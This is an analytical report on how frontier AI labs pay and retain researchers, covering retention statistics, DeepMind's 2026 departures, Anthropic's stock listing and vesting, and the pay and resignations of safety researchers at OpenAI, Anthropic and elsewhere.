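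Family ties help determine who moves when something else changes, such as the job market, but they can't explain a sudden change in migration, since people cared about their parents and children just as much in 2022. Chinese-born researchers who had returned from America told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours at Chinese companies. Being near family had presumably always appealed to them, but they returned once there were good jobs at home. A well-paid research post in Zurich or Paris could similarly draw Europeans back from California.

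### Start-ups that cannot match the labs

The labs' expansion has made it harder for British start-ups to hire. Dan Hyde, who runs the executive search firm Erevena, said it was putting pressure on local companies and making the best people harder to recruit, The Next Web reported. Jack & Jill's £360,000 minimum for engineers shows how much hiring can cost.

Suppose a start-up has raised £5 million and spends all of it on ten engineers. At £200,000 each, the money lasts 30 months. At £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's London band for research engineers, it lasts 23 months. At £360,000, it lasts less than 17 months, which gives the founders about a year less than at £200,000 to build a product and raise more money.

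Shares in a start-up can make up the difference only if the company does extremely well. An engineer who accepts £200,000 instead of £360,000 gives up £640,000 over four years. If they receive 1 per cent of the start-up, the company has to be worth £64 million for them to break even, assuming later investors don't reduce their share. If only one such company in ten succeeds and the rest are worth nothing, the successful one has to be worth £640 million. Anthropic's London staff also get shares, which raises the value a start-up has to reach.

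Most start-ups don't need people who can train frontier models. Britain has about 145,000 AI professionals by Interface's broad definition, and the roughly 600 empty places in Anthropic's new offices equal 0.4 per cent of them. Interface ranks Britain ahead of Germany, which has more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers, so the places probably equal less than 4 per cent of Britain's total in that narrower group. A start-up that uses other companies' models to build software for hospitals may barely notice the competition.

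The seven largest American technology companies also employ a much smaller share of AI workers in Europe (4 per cent) than in the United States (21 per cent), according to *The talent paradox*, a report by the technology investor Prosus. Those seven do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, the figures suggest that competition for staff is concentrated in a few cities and among engineers with experience that the labs want.

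Some start-ups may benefit from the labs in the long run. Researchers who come to London to work at Anthropic may later found companies there, as former DeepMind staff have done. Well-known founders can also raise enough money to match the labs' pay. Ineffable Intelligence, with more than a billion dollars, can offer researchers far more than a company with £5 million can. Start-ups that need one or two people with frontier experience but have only ordinary funding are likely to lose out.

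### What a comparison between cities could show

None of these studies links a researcher's decision to move with the offers they had. A lab with research teams in several European cities could provide a much better test if it raised pay in one city and left it unchanged in another. The effect of pay would then be roughly

effect = change in departures where pay rose − change in departures where it did not

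In this invented example, Google DeepMind matches its American pay in London but not in Paris, and the number of researchers who leave for the United States changes as follows.

| | Departures per 100 researchers, year before | Departures per 100 researchers, year after |
|---|---|---|
| London, where pay rose | 8 | 5 |
| Paris, where pay stayed the same | 6 | 5 |

Departures fell by three in London and by one in Paris, so closer pay would account for a reduction of about two. The comparison cancels out anything that affected both cities equally, such as a new American visa fee, but it would not account for OpenAI opening a large office in London that year, which would give researchers there another reason to stay.

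The lab's reason for raising pay could also distort the result. If DeepMind raised pay in London because an unusual number of people had just left, departures might have fallen the next year anyway. And the teams may be too small for a reliable answer. In an office of 20, one resignation changes the departure rate by five percentage points, so a study would need data from several labs or several years.

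Exchange rates could help show whether pay affects where researchers work, because labs don't control them. Labs pay London salaries in pounds, so a San Francisco salary becomes more attractive to people in London when the pound falls. If departures to California regularly rose after the pound fell, pay would be a likely cause. The effect would be weaker for London researchers paid partly in dollar-priced shares, and researchers might stay if they expected their employer to raise salaries soon to compensate.

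Meta's planned cuts in France could provide some evidence sooner. French researchers who leave the company could join a Paris start-up, take a job in Zurich without being subject to a visa quota, or apply for visas to work in London or California. If most chose Paris over better-paid offers elsewhere, that would suggest that paying American-level salaries in London and Zurich does little to draw people away from home.

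## Which labs keep their researchers, and how much does pay explain?

Anthropic seems to keep its researchers better than OpenAI does, while Google DeepMind lost an unusual number of well-known people in 2026. The most quoted figures exaggerate these differences because they combine how many people leave a lab with how fast it is hiring. Pay explains some of the departures, but the labs that offered the most cash have not kept the most people.

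### DeepMind's share of European hiring

DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki Data recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. This was the steepest fall Zeki found for any major lab in any region, Nolan reported in August 2026. The figures come from the same analysis as Zeki's count of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, which leaves out managers and executives.

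DeepMind's hiring probably fell by much less than its share of hiring did. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022, or about 86 per cent over three years. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate, there were about 1,860 hires in 2025–26 for every 1,000 in 2022–23. On that scale, DeepMind's hires would have fallen from 490 to 346, or by 29 per cent, while its share fell by 62 per cent.

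New competitors would have reduced DeepMind's share whatever they paid. By 2026 its competitors in Europe included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. If all six companies were equally attractive, each would make about 17 per cent of the hires. DeepMind's share is still slightly above that.

Mistral and Anthropic gained the most from DeepMind's decline in the region. Anthropic's London salaries matched its American ones by mid-2025, but there is no evidence that Mistral pays as much. Closer pay is therefore unlikely to be the only reason DeepMind lost ground.

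Of the people who left DeepMind worldwide in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The other 40 per cent went elsewhere, including to start-ups.

Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and in multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left in the past year and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But DeepMind hires more people than it loses. If it hired two people for every one who left, it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. It could still be worse off if the specialists who left were more experienced than those who joined.

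### What hires per leaver can and can't show

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for each departure. In 2025, Meta hired three for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22, according to Zeki.

A lab can raise its arrivals-to-departures ratio just by hiring faster, so Anthropic isn't necessarily about four times as good as OpenAI at keeping people, even though this ratio seems to suggest it. In this invented example, two labs lose the same number of people from the same starting staff.

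| | Staff at start of year | Leavers | Hires | Growth | Hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing lab | 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 150% | 16 |
| Slow-growing lab | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 10% | 2 |

With figures for both growth and hires per leaver, we can estimate how many people actually leave:

leavers as a share of staff at the start of the year = growth rate ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

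Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year, according to Zeki. At that rate, a staff of 100 would grow to 252 in a year. If Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, about 159 would have joined and seven would have left. OpenAI's equivalent staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year. If it hired 5.7 people for each one who left, it would have lost about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year.

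These estimates are rough, because the growth rates are yearly averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. If OpenAI grew by only 50 per cent in 2025, it lost about 11 per cent of its researchers and engineers that year. If Anthropic grew by 200 per cent, it lost nearly 10 per cent. Anthropic probably kept more of its people than OpenAI, but the gap could be anywhere from small to very large.

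Anthropic's low figure may also reflect how new its staff are. People seldom leave a job in the first few months, especially if their first shares vest after a year. If 2 per cent of people at every lab left in their first year and 12 per cent left in each later year, a lab with 60 per cent of its staff in their first year would lose 6 per cent of its staff a year, while a lab with only 10 per cent in their first year would lose 11 per cent. More people would leave the first lab each year once its hiring slowed, even if nobody there had become less happy.

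The same method gives no useful answer for DeepMind, because the result depends on how fast the lab is growing now. With two hires for every person who leaves, the share of staff leaving each year equals the annual growth rate. DeepMind has grown by an average of 27 per cent a year since 2022. If it is still growing that fast, 27 per cent of its staff leave each year, but if growth has slowed to 10 per cent, only 10 per cent do.

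The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 hires per departure to two may also be exaggerated. Google merged its Brain team into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted those people as hires, the ratio that quarter was unusually high. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, so its figure for the third quarter covers at most two months, during which several prominent people left.

### Two-year retention rates

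A retention rate avoids some of these problems by following people hired in the same period. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, calculated what share of hires were still at each company at the end of their second year. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent, DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. The next table converts these rates into yearly losses and compares them with the estimates from Zeki's data.

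| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year | Estimate from Zeki's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 12% | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 21% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | – |

Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI by two different methods, so the difference is more likely to be real. SignalFire's figures cover all employees in 2023 and 2024, while Zeki's ratios cover researchers and engineers in 2025.

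The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Anthropic had few employees at the time, so if SignalFire followed 150 of them, for example, a gap of two percentage points would be three people. Meta's rate covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. Meta also laid off thousands of people in 2023, and a retention rate doesn't distinguish layoffs from resignations.

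SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. It is unclear whether these ratios compare rates or numbers of people. If they compare numbers, lab size matters a lot. When 1 per cent of engineers at a lab of 3,000 move to a lab of 300, and 1 per cent of the smaller lab's engineers move the other way, 30 people go one way and three the other. The ratio is ten to one even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. SignalFire points out that some of the movement from DeepMind was likely because its team was larger and longer-serving.

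There are no newer retention rates for individual labs. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) left them out, but it found that about 9 per cent of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year. Thirteen of the 29 researchers named on DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have since left, or about 11 per cent a year. Even one of DeepMind's hardest-hit teams has therefore not lost people much faster than large technology companies normally lose engineers.

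In August 2026 the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked companies by how hard it is to hire their staff away. Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and DeepMind fifth, according to the Thai news site RYT9. SignalFire's figures had put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI may have overtaken it. But the Christian & Timbers ranking was part of research into engineers who install AI systems for customers, and the order could be different for people who train models.

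### How staff can be new when few people leave

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This might sound as if people leave quickly, but it is what we would expect if nobody had ever left. A company that grows steadily by 152 per cent a year doubles its staff about every nine months:

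time to double = ln 2 ÷ ln 2.52 ≈ 0.75 years

Half of the staff must then have joined in the last nine months. If the number of people leaving each year is equal to 7 per cent of the starting staff, median tenure falls only to about eight and a half months. So we can learn from the median how fast the company has been hiring, but almost nothing about how long people stay.

Anthropic's rapid growth also limits what SignalFire's retention rate can show about the company today. With 152 per cent annual growth, only about 16 per cent of the current staff could have been there for at least two years. The 80 per cent rate describes people who joined a small private company by the end of 2022, when the value of its shares was very uncertain. People who joined a company of several thousand people in 2026, just before its stock-market listing, may behave differently.

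### Why people left DeepMind

DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026 Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. In August Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. That same afternoon DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became its chairman.

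Three current and two former employees gave Nolan four reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Two of these concern pay, but nobody ranked the four, and the three current employees were explaining other people's decisions.

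Nolan (2026) describes the frustration in more detail in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*. Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise AI coding. Staff in London worried that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of the lab, works there and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Some employees also opposed the company's defence contracts. Google denied that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

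Some researchers could no longer do the work they had joined to do. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold2 authors to other projects during the previous year, including Gemini. Someone who had spent years on protein structure might leave a job improving a chatbot even without an offer of more money. But they would probably also have had a very good offer from a rival, so it is hard to know whether the change of work or the offer mattered more.

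The timing suggests that shares were not the whole explanation. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, found relatively few confirmed departures of senior DeepMind leaders after 5 August. Anthropic's staff were still receiving shares in a private company until it listed on 19 November. If people had been leaving mainly in the hope of a gain at the listing, more should have left in September and October. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, did join Anthropic on 16 November, but this was not a research job. The lull may also mean that the people most eager to leave had already gone.

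### Co-founders who walked away

Start-ups can lose people who stand to gain a great deal by staying. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. A few days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones.

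Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Andrew Tulloch had gone to Meta and Luke Metz back to OpenAI. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, a list of publicly reported moves, includes six researchers who left Thinking Machines, four of them for OpenAI. It covers only 14 moves, so it is useful for following well-known people but not for measuring how many people leave a lab.

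Co-founders normally own far more of a company than later recruits do, and may lose unvested shares if they leave, so pay alone would usually give them a strong reason to stay. But they may have lost confidence that those shares would be worth much, and OpenAI could offer more computing power and a better chance of cash. The terms of Weng's new job are not public. Her stated reason is also plausible on its own, since a co-founder has to raise money and manage people as well as do research.

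### Labs that pay more don't keep more people

Pay does not seem to be the main reason researchers stay. Meta made the largest known offers in 2025, but it hired only three people for each one who left that year, and several of its best-known recruits have since left. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers and hired 22 people for each one who left. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, yet it seems to have lost people faster than Anthropic.

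This comparison doesn't prove that pay has no effect, because a lab that has trouble keeping researchers may pay more for that reason. Meta and OpenAI might have lost many more researchers if they had paid less.

Researchers who turned down Meta's cash to stay at Anthropic did not necessarily make a financial sacrifice. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, roughly eight times as much. The price per share rose less because the company had issued new shares, but a researcher who kept $2 million of Anthropic shares in 2025 could easily have ended up with more than $10 million. The decision to stay therefore doesn't show whether researchers were motivated by the company's mission or by the expectation that its shares would rise.

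Growing equity doesn't fully explain the difference either. OpenAI's value was also rising fast in 2023 and 2024, but SignalFire found that it kept far fewer of its recruits. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, which probably unsettled staff for reasons that had little to do with pay. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's higher retention to its culture and the autonomy it gives researchers, but did not test this explanation against others.

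Radical Ventures, an AI investment firm, goes further and argues that the companies recruiting successfully have realised that it "isn't really about comp anymore". That may be true of researchers who already have plenty of money. But an investor in start-ups has a reason to say it, since most start-ups can't match the labs' pay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that growing numbers of people are joining for the money and not for the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). High pay can attract people without making them loyal, and someone who joined for the shares may leave when another company's shares look more promising.

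Anthropic has reportedly tried to identify such people in interviews. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is probably less useful now that it is public, because some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get a job at Anthropic, and a good coach will have prepared them for it.

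### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could show the extent to which money has kept its staff from leaving, because many of them can now start selling their shares. At the offer price of $83, employees held an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). At least 400 early employees each held $100 million or more.

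The estimate probably leaves out the seven co-founders, who together hold about $139 billion. On the first day of trading, non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares, or at most 315 million shares according to MarketWatch. If that was exactly 10 per cent, the group owned 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83 a share. That total could include $232 billion held by current employees.

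The average is still a poor guide to what most employees own. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the listing, and Kedrosky estimates that half had been there less than nine months. These newer employees received their shares at much higher prices than people who joined in 2022, and most of those shares have probably not vested.

Under the prospectus, the lock-up ends in stages. After the first day, insiders, including investors and staff, can begin selling more shares on the following dates.

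| Date | Additional shares that insiders may sell |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Employees can sell another 35 per cent of their stock after the 2026 results. Someone with the average $44 million could have sold $4.4 million of shares on the first day and could sell a further $15.4 million in 2027, if the price stayed at $83. More shares become available about every two weeks after each later set of results, until none are locked up.

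Anthropic's shares lost about a fifth of their opening price in the first two days of trading and closed at $88.30. On 28 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped from $1.76 trillion on the first day to closer to $1 trillion. The two figures may count shares differently, so the price probably fell by less than they suggest. At $83 a share, the 13.4 billion shares outstanding are worth $1.1 trillion, while the usual figure of $1.5 trillion seems to include shares the company has yet to issue.

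### Will Anthropic's employees leave?

Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. An employee with $20 million in cash can retire, found a company or do unpaid research. The most prominent don't need their own money to found a company, as investors have given former DeepMind researchers more than a billion dollars to start one. Anthropic's filing also lists its dependence on key staff as a risk, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026).

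Anthropic's growth may make leaving easier for people who joined when it was a small research group. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Early employees have the most money and may also feel the company has changed the most.

Employees who resign keep their vested shares, so the lock-up does less to retain them than it might seem. The first-day release covered former employees too. Some people may wait for the lock-up to end because they need the cash to start something new, but they don't have to work at Anthropic while they wait.

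Vesting is a much stronger reason to stay. Suppose two researchers each received $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. One joined two years ago, at a hypothetical $10 a share, and got 400,000 shares. The other joined just before the listing, at $83 a share, and got about 48,000.

| At $88.30 a share | Joined two years ago | Joined just before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Value already vested | $17.7 million | None |
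| Value still to vest | $17.7 million | $4.3 million |
| Value vesting each year | $8.8 million | $1.1 million |

A rival would have to offer the first researcher an extra $8.8 million a year to make up for the lost shares, but an ordinary offer could make up for the second researcher's lost shares. Anthropic might therefore lose more of its recent recruits than its early ones over the next two years, although people usually expect the opposite after a listing. The first researcher would become easier to hire once the old grant had fully vested, because a new grant would probably be worth far less each year.

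If the share price halved, the first researcher would still have $4.4 million vesting each year. The second would have about $530,000, and a rival could offer a new $4 million grant at its own current share price. Anthropic could respond by giving its recent recruits more shares, but doing this for thousands of people would be expensive and would reduce the value of everyone else's holding.

There are other reasons to expect most people to stay. Employees no longer have to leave or find a private buyer to turn their shares into cash. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It can therefore afford to make counteroffers if Amodei changes his mind about them. People who care about the work may also find few better places to do it.

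The timing of departures would be more revealing than the total. If people mostly leave soon after their large early grants finish vesting, money was probably holding many of them. If they leave while they still have millions of dollars of unvested shares, something else mattered more to them. A fall in the share price would also help separate these explanations, because it reduces the cost of leaving for everyone but changes little about the work itself.

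A few resignations in the next few months would not amount to an exodus. If 7 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left in a year, that would be about 30 people a month. Newspapers will probably report only the departures of well-known researchers, so it could take until well after the 2026 results to tell whether the rate has risen.

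## Do labs pay and keep safety researchers as they do others?

Anthropic advertises a lower maximum salary for alignment research (on making AI systems do what people intend) than for its best-paid capabilities research (on making them more able). But some capabilities jobs have the same lower maximum, and one safety job has the higher one. Retention is harder to compare because SignalFire's and Zeki's figures don't separate safety researchers from their colleagues. OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024, and those who explained publicly why they left mostly objected to the company's priorities, not their pay.

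### The same minimum, a different maximum

In March 2026 Anthropic offered $350,000 to $500,000 for alignment research in San Francisco and up to $850,000 for its Discovery post there. The alignment range was the same in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June. In London, Anthropic offered £260,000 to £370,000 for alignment research in April and up to £630,000 for its Science of Scaling post, a maximum it was still advertising in August.

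Salaries were lower at the start of the year, but the pattern was similar. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000 in February. The table compares pay for alignment research with pay for the best-paid capabilities posts in the same city at about the same time.

| City and date | Alignment research | Best-paid capabilities posts | Gap between maximums |
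|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, early 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | 39% |
| London, early 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | £250,000–£435,000 | 38% |
| San Francisco, March to June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | 41% |
| London, April to June 2026 | £260,000–£370,000 | £260,000–£630,000 | 41% |

The minimums match in every row, so someone who starts near the bottom of the pay band may lose nothing by choosing safety work. At market exchange rates, alignment pay is also about equal in the two cities.

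However, the lower maximum also applies to some capabilities research. In March 2026, Anthropic's London post in production model post-training had the same pay band as alignment research. By contrast, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* post offered $320,000 to $850,000 in San Francisco that spring. The red team builds autonomous AI systems to learn how dangerous they could be, then develops AI agents to defend against them. The post's minimum was $30,000 lower than for alignment research, but its maximum was $350,000 higher.

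Anthropic may use a wide pay band when one advertisement covers several levels of seniority. Its older advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, from around the start of 2025, supports this. The range was £230,000 to £515,000, although Anthropic preferred people based near San Francisco. A year later the London maximum was £270,000. Anthropic is unlikely to have halved its senior alignment researchers' pay while competition for staff was growing. It more probably stopped including senior posts in the same advertisement.

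Labs could still pay safety researchers less than others. By Epoch AI's estimates, a researcher who saved Anthropic 1 per cent of its 2025 training compute would have saved it $41 million, and it is much harder to put a price on a better way of detecting deception. Safety researchers may also accept less because they care about the work. If someone would give up $100,000 a year to do alignment research, a lab can hire them for $100,000 less than a capabilities post would pay.

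The commercial value of alignment research may be rising. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have struggled to make their most powerful models safe enough for public release. A lab can't earn much from a model it considers too unsafe to sell. If a release would bring in an extra $200 million a month, an alignment researcher who made it possible two months earlier would be worth $400 million to the company, far more than the compute saving. Labs that reason this way should start bidding for alignment researchers as they do for people who can scale up training.

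There is less evidence about other labs. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 plus equity. Its visa applications that quarter listed base salaries of up to $685,000 for AI researchers, so the head of preparedness could have had a salary 19 per cent below that of the best-paid researcher. But the advertisement didn't say how much equity came with the job.

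### How many safety researchers there are

About 60 of the more than 200 people at Anthropic's London office in April 2026 were safety researchers, or up to 30 per cent. Their share of the research staff must have been higher, because the office also employs salespeople and others who do no research. London is probably not typical of the company, though. According to the April advertisement, the alignment team's hub was in San Francisco, growing the teams there came first, and London applicants might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. So a London researcher doesn't have an equal chance of getting the job, even at equal pay.

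The best-known count for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the company and former member of its governance team. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His figures exclude many people whom OpenAI would count as safety staff, such as those who stop customers from misusing ChatGPT.

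The share of a lab's researchers who work on safety can differ by a factor of four depending on how safety work is defined. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment and another 150 test models for dangerous abilities or build filters against misuse. The lab could truthfully say that 20 per cent of its researchers work on safety, while a critic who counts only alignment could truthfully say 5 per cent.

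### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. Within two weeks of leaving, Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

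More people left OpenAI that year. John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment, but left about six months later and joined Thinking Machines. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, resigned to do research with fewer constraints on publishing, and the company disbanded his team too. Lilian Weng, who had led the safety systems team, left in November.

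By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff within months. SignalFire's retention rate for the whole company over roughly the same period implies that about 18 per cent of employees left each year. Even if Kokotajlo's figures are somewhat off, safety researchers seem to have left much faster than their colleagues. However, some of the 14 people he counted as lost may have moved to other jobs at OpenAI, which would be a loss to safety research but not to the company.

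### Departures in 2025 and 2026

There were fewer well-known departures in 2025. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August to start an investment firm that would also support AI safety research. Around the end of the year Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, left and joined Leike's team at Anthropic.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes several people responsible for safety at leading labs publicly quitting within a single week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that developed safeguards, warned that the world was "in peril" and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI also disbanded its small mission alignment team and reassigned the staff. A former xAI employee told The Verge that safety there was "a dead org".

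Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Unlike Leike, who complained about resources, Turner objected to how a customer might use the technology.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew the most attention, had not worked on safety. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In September 2026 he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway.

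Coxon worried that Anthropic would later sacrifice safety to beat its rivals, though he did not accuse it of having already done so. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). By November he was arguing at Stanford University for slower AI development, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026).

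OpenAI lost more safety staff in the autumn. On 1 October it said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three worked on safety, and the company accused them of sharing material with an outside AI safety organisation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*).

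Two days later David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI. He had helped write the company's framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He thought OpenAI could no longer rely on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, and he wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

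Hardly any of these people mentioned pay. That is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because someone who leaves alignment research for a better-paid capabilities job has no reason to publish an open letter about it. The list is also too short to show whether labs lose safety researchers faster than other researchers. If Anthropic's roughly 60 safety researchers in London leave at the rate estimated for the whole company, 7 to 11 per cent a year, four to seven of them will go each year, most without making the news.

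### A raise for changing field

Higher pay could draw people out of safety research even if they stay with the same employer. An alignment researcher in San Francisco who moved from the top of the alignment pay band to the top of the highest band would gain $350,000 a year, a 70 per cent raise, although roughly half of it would go in tax. A junior colleague at the bottom of the alignment band might gain nothing by moving. If pay does lead people to leave safety research, it should therefore mainly affect senior researchers, who are also the hardest to replace.

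Many safety researchers could move to capabilities research. In its advertisement for alignment researchers, Anthropic asks for machine learning experience and says that experience with large language models and reinforcement learning helps, all of which is useful in capabilities research too. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI in 2026. The new job is on recursive self-improvement but may include making that process safe, so it's not clear that Weng left safety research or did so for money.

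Higher pay for everyone can also help safety research by attracting people who could not otherwise afford to do it or would have worked at a bank. The choice between safety and capabilities work depends on the difference in pay between them. A lab that wanted more safety researchers could offer them the same maximum salary as its best-paid capabilities staff, as Anthropic already does for one red-team post.

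### Shares and keeping quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI could use shares that employees already owned to discourage them from criticising it. Vox reported that month that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and could not reveal that the promise existed. If they refused to sign, they risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

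OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report. It told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise, and said it had never actually taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat can work even if the company never carries it out:

expected cost of speaking = value of the shares at risk × chance of losing them

Someone with $2 million of vested shares and a 10 per cent chance of losing them by speaking out would face an expected loss of $200,000, which few people would accept to publish a blog post. The clause could also have deterred people from warning others that it existed, which would explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it.

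Coxon's case suggests that withdrawing the old terms made a difference. He still owned OpenAI equity when he publicly accused the company of irresponsibility, which could have put his shares at risk under those terms.

Coxon gave up unvested shares by quitting Anthropic after four months, two months before the first of them would have vested. If, for example, the grant had been worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought in $500,000. Coxon pointed out that leaving early removed any reason to talk up Anthropic's value, which made the warning more credible. Not everyone can be expected to do the same, because Coxon had equity from a previous job, and an early Anthropic employee may have millions of dollars of shares vesting every year.

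Employees can also criticise a lab without resigning, and owning shares doesn't stop all of them from doing so. After Coxon's post, two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

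However, these statements were mostly about the technology or the whole industry, and Anthropic's chief executive has also said publicly that development is moving too fast. Disclosing a specific failure at one's own lab is riskier. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage others from talking to outside experts, even if the company was right that they broke its rules. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to guard details that could help a rival or a criminal, but employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share may say nothing.

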